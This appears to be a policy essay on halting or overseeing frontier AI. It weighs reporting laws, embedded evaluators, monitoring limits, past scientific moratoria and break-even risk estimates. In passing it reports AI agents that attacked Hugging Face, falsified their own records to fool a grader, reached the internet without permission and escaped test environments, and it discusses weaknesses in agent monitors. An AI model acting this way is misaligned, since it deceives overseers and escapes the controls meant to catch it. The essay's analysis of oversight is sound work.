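Even if every country stopped large training runs, manufacturers could keep making better chips and researchers could keep finding more efficient algorithms. Suppose the computing power available for a training run doubled each year of a two-year halt, and the efficiency of the algorithms tripled each year. The first run afterwards could have the effect of one 36 times as large as the last run before the halt. Developers might then skip the moderately dangerous systems whose failures would have warned them about the next ones. Anthropic expects smaller-scale work to recover part of its delay, which is a smaller example of how progress can continue while a large run is on hold.

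Governments could prevent such a leap by limiting the size of the first training runs after a halt, for example by capping each at twice the size of the one before. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which would limit how much computing power could accumulate.

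Safety research could also advance during a halt. If it advanced faster than chips and algorithms did, people would be better prepared for the leap. But the Sanders bill might slow this research too, because safety researchers often need to modify large models to learn how dangerous behaviour arises and how to remove it. A halt would be more useful if it let them do this under supervision.

### What a halt would delay

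Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". People could keep using released models, and developers could build new ones below the threshold. But the bill would stop some useful work. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune a large model to read its scans would have to wait for the new department, even if the resulting system had no chance of escaping human control.

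Amodei's waiting period would delay much less of this work. It would restrict only the use of a new model to build its successors, so doctors and scientists could use the model while the developer waited. Supporters of a ban can object that models would keep getting more powerful. Patients might get new treatments sooner under Amodei's plan than under a ban, but they would also face any danger from those more powerful models.

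## Monitoring, testing and reporting duties

The EU and several American states already let developers continue their work as long as they assess the danger, publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to officials. These rules are milder than a halt, which Congress has not passed. How much officials and the public learn from them depends on how the rules define a loss of control.

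### Loss of control as a legal term

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the broadest definition of loss of control. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if nobody gets hurt. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess this risk for their most capable models and send their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. They also promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

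Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on anyone who offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

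Signatories must make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users a way to report incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" counts as one such risk, but only if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring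 more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage.

Reportable incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so a model's escape from its developer would not trigger that clause if nobody was hurt. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

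Many companies had safety frameworks before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own policy, which is stronger than a voluntary promise. But the developer still writes the policy and can loosen it later, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's definitions more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services,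 and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own bill, SB 315, so a developer may have to report the same incident to several states.

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion in the EU and $1 million in California. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could treat California's fine as a business expense, though it would also risk lawsuits and leaks by its staff.

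### Promises without penalties

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable.

The following month, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a more useful definition alongside ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. The AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes cases in which a criminal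 tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because someone instructed the agent.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want companies to share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate. They also want companies to restrict agents' network access, plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, and have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails.

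Two international schemes are less developed. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, along with a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but only if the government using it already knew what had happened, which may depend on a company's report.

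Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office. Developers would accept outside checks and report incidents quickly. Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will agree to the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He has acknowledged that governments may need to act sooner. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants common international principles before a dedicated British AI law, for which the government has no timetable.

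A declaration led by Finland goes further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries backed it, including Germany and Canada, but the United States, China and Britain had not when Nation.Cymru published *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* in September. Mandatory testing would accomplish much more if it applied in the United States and China, where most frontier development happens.

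### Whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack

The July attack is a good test of these rules because it was serious but injured nobody.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they report, and to whom | Penalty | A report of the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Developers of the most capable models offered in the EU | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act | Probably |
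| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | Arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, to the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Arguable, had it been in force |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | None | No |
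| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not settled | Incidents and known risks, to governments and the public | Not settled | Intended |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Incidents, to each other | None | No duty on OpenAI |

The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model, including a cyberattack. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. It is unclear whether this duty applied, mainly because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the Act's duties concern models offered on the European market.

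In California, the clause about death or injury clearly doesn't apply. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to elicit such deception. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records during a test of hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool an imagined grader, and a court might not count that as getting around the company's controls or monitoring.

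California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That description is reasonable in ordinary English, but SB 53's clause on loss of control is much narrower.

The warning signs before July are an even harder test for reporting rules. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that models in training had found a way to reach the internet without authorisation two months earlier. California's clause on injury would not have required a report of this either. The American agencies' definition of a near miss probably would have covered it, had the definition existed then, but sharing near misses is voluntary. Britain may go further. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers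 want to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of near misses.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that incident reports can give early warning of larger harms. The events at OpenAI fit that argument well, because an official who learned in May that agents were getting around their barriers could have asked why the company was still running thousands of them.

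### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary testing

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to design the voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. This part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies therefore can't turn the scheme into a licensing requirement, though Congress could still create one by law. The clause doesn't cover incident reports.

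The scheme also tests for hacking ability rather than loss of control. The director of the NSA decides which models it covers, using a classified assessment of that ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but resisted correction might not be covered. The signed order was narrower than an earlier draft, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that prominent technology executives had pushed back.

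Voluntary testing has already produced valuable evidence, including from AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release, but companies and governments can withdraw access. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest models again. Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident this would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

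Even testers with access may not get to examine the final product. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI couldn't properly verify the released version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company and can examine how it trains and uses its models, as well as its finished products. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, giving them "employee-like access".

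This would be a large change. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies initially sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

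Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. METR's right to question redactions is useful but limited, as its heavily redacted report on Anthropic's pace of development showed.

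OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo and METR had tested its models before, Transluce examines the quality of AI evaluations, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. The details are in the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture |
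| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against the company | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
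| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms both protect and limit its independence. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

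Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both positions.

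OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting capable critics when no law required it to, but it has not given them employee-like access. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. That omission is serious because only someone inside the company could reliably check this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

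Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, and many countries restrict the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. AI evaluators could adopt similar restrictions without waiting for a law.

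Outside reviewers have already found problems, such as the weak evidence METR found in Anthropic's February risk report. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### Whether monitoring can do what is asked of it

A good model monitor would still leave people with a great deal to check. Suppose a share *b* of an AI system's tasks involve serious misbehaviour. The monitor flags a share *d* of the bad tasks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless tasks. The share of its flags that are correct is

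*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose *b* is 0.063 per cent, the rate in OpenAI's rerun of staff tasks. A million tasks would then include 630 bad ones. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 10,600 flags, of which 567 would be correct. Reviewers would read about 19 flags for each real case they found, and the monitor would miss 63 others.

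Companies can use more AI to sort the flags, but it may sort them badly. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the AI agents analysing its records often produced results that were "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

Monitoring what agents do is easier than monitoring why they do it. A company can log every file an agent opens and block its access to the internet without knowing anything about its motives. The American agencies mostly recommend such controls. They also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in those controls, which is sensible given that agents repeatedly did so over the summer.

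In a more ambitious project at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting the company, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is false, the third becomes much harder to support, since finding no attempts might only mean that the monitors missed them.

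OpenAI has reported that its models' written reasoning has become harder to monitor. AISI published a report in May on how AI could become harder to oversee, and in October it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. Even if a law requires companies to use the best available monitoring, that monitoring may still be inadequate. If oversight gets worse while models improve, companies could comply fully with a reporting law and still know less each year about what their models are doing.

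### Evidence at a modest cost

The best argument for these duties is that they produce evidence we would not get just by waiting. We learn little about the size of the danger from surviving a decade, but we can learn more from smaller incidents, which are more common.

Suppose you think the danger is equally likely to be high or low, and that the chance of a serious control incident this year is 60 per cent if it is high and 20 per cent if it is low. Learning of an incident would raise your probability that the danger is high from 50 to 75 per cent. A year without one would lower it to 33 per cent. But if companies concealed half of all incidents, a year without a reported incident would lower it only to 44 per cent. Mandatory reporting is therefore valuable even to people who think the fear is exaggerated, because it makes a year without reported incidents stronger evidence for their view.

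Opponents say that governments should not burden companies because of a speculative harm. The executive order promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed Britain's focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Companies have good reasons to dislike duplicate reports and to protect their trade secrets. But California reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, and companies would have to report actual incidents, such as the one that forced Hugging Face to repair its servers.

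People who want a halt make the opposite criticism, that monitoring makes a dangerous race look respectable. Reuters reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. None of these agreements lets the evaluators stop a training run if they find something alarming, so a company could publish the finding, promise improvements and continue.

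This criticism is persuasive against relying on monitoring alone, but weaker as a reason to do without it, since a government that wanted to order a halt would need much of the same information. Lawmakers could partly answer the criticism by specifying in advance which findings would stop a training run. Companies would then have much more to lose from an honest report, so such a law would need evaluators they could not choose or dismiss.

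## Earlier moratoria on technologies thought too dangerous

Scientists and governments have halted work on technologies they feared before, sometimes with no evidence that the work had harmed anyone. Three of these halts were in biology, where researchers feared, as many now do with AI, that they might create something nobody could bring back under control. Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is a warning that halting a technology can also do harm, since it probably led to additional deaths.

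### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. His team could then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991) tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

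Scientists had little evidence of danger. Those who met in January 1973 found no sign of increased cancer among the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. But that summer, researchers learned that a new enzyme made it easy to splice DNA from almost any two sources. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

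In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins;
- experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer.

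The eleven signatories admitted they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he was already doing and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought the letter pompous. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium. Both had helped lead it, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

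About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and argued for three days about viruses and bacteria. Then a panel of lawyers explained how courts might treat a laboratory whose work injured someone, and predicted that government would insist on having a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter that called for the moratorium. Watson now thought the proposed restrictions went too far.

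The halt had lasted about seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed replacing it with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, such as wearing lab coats and not eating in the laboratory. For the riskiest permitted experiments, they needed air locks and showers. They would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory, which participants thought could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

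The NIH turned these ideas into formal guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, where researchers wore full-body suits. By then, Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists", and some local communities were threatening their own bans. The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, but most companies chose to follow them too, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

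| Date | What researchers had to do |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Defer two types of experiment, voluntarily |
| February 1975 | Resume most work with safeguards |
| June 1976 | Follow the NIH's four levels of containment |
| January 1979 | Follow looser rules, with many harmless experiments exempt |
| January 1980 | Take fewer precautions in many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies |
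| July 1981 | Follow no NIH rules for most work with K-12 |

The NIH loosened the rules because experts on infection showed that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic. The molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had consulted too few such experts. Fredrickson says that the guidelines needed revision within six months, but the NIH took two and a half years to finish one. It had not included a procedure for changing them, and it also had to deal with public hearings and lawsuits. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. According to Distillations, Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues.

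Others thought the scientists had kept too much control. The activist group Science for the People wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually made people distrust them. The complaint is reasonable, since Berg chose who came to Asilomar, and he and Singer acknowledge that the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering.

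The fear seems to have been mostly mistaken. According to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of these experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health. Pupils at good high schools were doing them too.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new ability. In the controversial kind, scientists make viruses more contagious or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, two laboratories announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

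In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, after a series of mistakes in American government laboratories. Earlier that year, staff at the Centers for Disease Control had handled anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposals of this kind individually.

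This fear had better evidence behind it than the one in 1974, because scientists had already made the altered flu viruses and the accidents showed that even expert laboratories make mistakes. But scientists openly disagreed about the pause, and it restricted only federal funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on. Nobody has connected the paused projects with an outbreak. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether covid-19 came from a laboratory. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for this type of dangerous research.

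### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only right-handed building blocks for DNA and only left-handed ones for proteins. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and it could infect people, animals and plants.

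Nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that somebody could within 10 to 30 years, according to two of them writing in Think Global Health. They said nobody should try "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported, and asked funders not to support the work. Some of the signatories had previously received a $3 million grant to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They were giving up their own project, which makes it hard to accuse them of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit.

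The danger remains theoretical, however, and some experts think the warning was one-sided. In AAI (2025), a news report from the American Association of Immunologists, Dr Perrin objects that the warning says too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that could help. BBC Science Focus notes that mirror-image molecules might also make good medicines, because they seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune response. Researchers who develop such medicines with no wish to build a mirror bacterium may still produce parts that someone else could use to build one.

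Scientists have since argued about where to draw the line. A 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology, held in the spirit of Asilomar, repeated in a statement that nobody should create mirror life without convincing evidence of safety. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the parts. The call has so far required researchers to give up little, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by now, but it will be harder to follow once somebody can.

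### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the German government immediately shut almost half of the country's nuclear power stations and decided to close the rest by 2022. The last ones closed in April 2023. The ban set no conditions under which the plants could reopen. The plants were still generating electricity when they closed, and Germany had to replace it.

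Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power station records and machine learning to estimate how much electricity each source would have produced if the nuclear plants had not closed. They concluded that coal and imported electricity had mostly filled the gap. They then estimated the extra air pollution, the deaths it caused and the value of the lives lost.

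The summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from 1,100 additional deaths annually. These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per life. A lower value per life would reduce the cost in dollars but not the number of deaths.

The estimate is uncertain. In the version published in 2022, the annual cost was between €3 billion and €8 billion, well below the first figure. Germany had also planned since 2002 to close its reactors by about 2022, and had extended their lives only a few months before Fukushima, so fear of another Fukushima caused only part of the phase-out. The study is also better at estimating how existing power stations would have run than which new ones companies would have built. If the phase-out encouraged investment in wind and solar power, its long-term cost could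 be lower.

These objections weaken the estimate, but they probably don't reverse the conclusion. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. For example, if an accident cost €300 billion, the closed reactors would have to cause more than one accident a century to justify the phase-out, even at the lowest estimate of its cost. Deaths from air pollution attract less attention than deaths in a nuclear accident because nobody can identify which ones the closures caused. If a halt in AI delayed a medicine, the people who died waiting for it would be equally hard to identify.

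### Why some halts hold

Five conditions seem to help a halt hold when nobody forces researchers to comply. Grace, in a case study of Asilomar, considers some of the same factors, including the size of the field and commercial involvement. These scores are rough judgements:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
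| Few people can do the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Others can see who is doing it | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stopping loses little profit | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| The scientists agree to stop | Yes | Divided | Mostly | Divided |
| Everyone knows when it ends | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Berg could reach most of the scientists who mattered, and the NIH paid for most of their research. Similarly, only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But some of them are Chinese, and thousands of people can modify a powerful model once a developer has released it.

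Molecular biologists also had little reason to cheat in secret because, as Fredrickson points out, scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it. AI companies, however, can benefit from a secret model because their own staff can use it. Outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, so they could confirm little about the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026.

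The profits at stake are the biggest obstacle to a moratorium on frontier AI. In 1975, Berg and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA. A long halt in AI development, by contrast, would threaten much of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation.

AI researchers are also divided. Some have called for a halt, but the AI Impacts survey found as much optimism about faster AI progress as about slower progress.

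The Berg letter promised a meeting within months, which made its moratorium easier to accept. The condition for ending the halt on mirror life is clear in principle, but researchers may struggle to show that mirror bacteria are safe without making any. In AI, the Sanders bill sets a condition for ending its halt on large models but not its ban on superintelligence. OpenAI's broadest pause depended on the company's own confidence in its safeguards.

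The scientists at Asilomar also had a safeguard that could replace the halt. They could weaken their bacteria and test whether the bacteria survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have no safeguard they trust as much, and in 2026 agents repeatedly got out of test environments that were supposed to contain them.

Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since people are more likely to remember halts that held. Poor scores also don't mean a halt in AI is impossible. Germany's power companies stood to lose a lot of money, but they closed their reactors because the law required it and nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret. The comparison suggests that an AI halt would need legal force and inspection to last.

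### Judging a disaster that never came

If people stop doing something they think is dangerous and no disaster follows, the fear may have been mistaken or the precaution may have worked, so supporters and opponents of a halt can each claim to have been right. Fredrickson wrote that nobody should judge Asilomar by the hazards that did not appear afterwards. The scientists there had to decide without knowing what would happen.

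Hindsight is still useful for judging whether the fear was correct, provided that people eventually do the thing they feared. Recombinant DNA is the clearest case because the NIH relaxed its rules in stages while the number of experiments grew. If each experiment had the same chance *q* of starting an epidemic, the chance of getting through *n* experiments without one would be

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Even if *q* were only 3 in a million, a million experiments would have a 5 per cent chance of passing without an epidemic. The millions of uneventful experiments since 1974 are therefore good evidence that the typical experiment is very safe, but weaker evidence about the few most dangerous kinds, which scientists did rarely or under strict containment.

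The other halts provide no such test. Nobody can know whether a reactor Germany closed would have had an accident, and if scientists never make mirror bacteria, they may never find out how dangerous the bacteria would have been.

Governments could copy the relaxation of the DNA rules by allowing slightly more capable AI systems at each stage and watching what happens. This would work well if dangerous systems caused small accidents before large ones. But K-12 remained much the same bacterium from year to year, while AI models keep becoming more capable. A million safe runs of one model would reveal little about a later model with new abilities, and even less if the later model behaved well only until it could resist correction.

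## How large a risk would justify a halt

A government considering a halt has to decide without knowing whether the disaster would otherwise happen. It can still work out how probable the disaster would have to be to justify a halt, and which other guesses matter as much as that probability.

### A break-even calculation

Most of the figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a government could delay powerful AI by two years, and that losing control of it would kill all 8 billion people alive. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 124 million in two years. If the AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 12 million people would die because of the delay.

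Let *p* be the probability of the disaster without the delay, and *r* the share of that risk which the delay removes. With a loss *L* and a cost *C*, the delay breaks even at

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

| Deaths the AI would have prevented | Delay removes all the risk | Half the risk | A tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth (12 million) | 0.16% | 0.31% | 1.6% |
| All (124 million) | 1.6% | 3.1% | 16% |

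The share of the risk that a delay removes matters as much as the risk itself. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century is 0.38 per cent. If they are right, the delay in the first row would be justified if it removed about two-fifths of the risk. At the specialists' estimate of 3 per cent, it would need to remove only a twentieth.

The example counts every death equally, although a child killed in a catastrophe would lose more years than a patient who dies at 85. It also ignores future generations. Both simplifications make the delay look worse. But the example also leaves out economic growth and the possibility that AI would greatly extend people's lives, and those omissions make the delay look better.

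### What extra wealth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. People should use it until

*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings growth worth *g* and an expected loss of *δ* × *v*(*c*). Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v*(*c*) is now about 6.

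If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should keep using AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead, *g*/*δ* is 5, and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

How long people should continue at the lower risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which Jones represents with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a total risk of 4 per cent.

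The difference is so large because, when *γ* is 2, wealth can add only a limited amount to the value of life. On the scale Jones uses, life at today's average consumption is worth 6 and life with infinite consumption is worth 7. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of an average person's life by only a sixth, so she has little reason to risk dying for it.

The second model has a single risk of extinction, which people face when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

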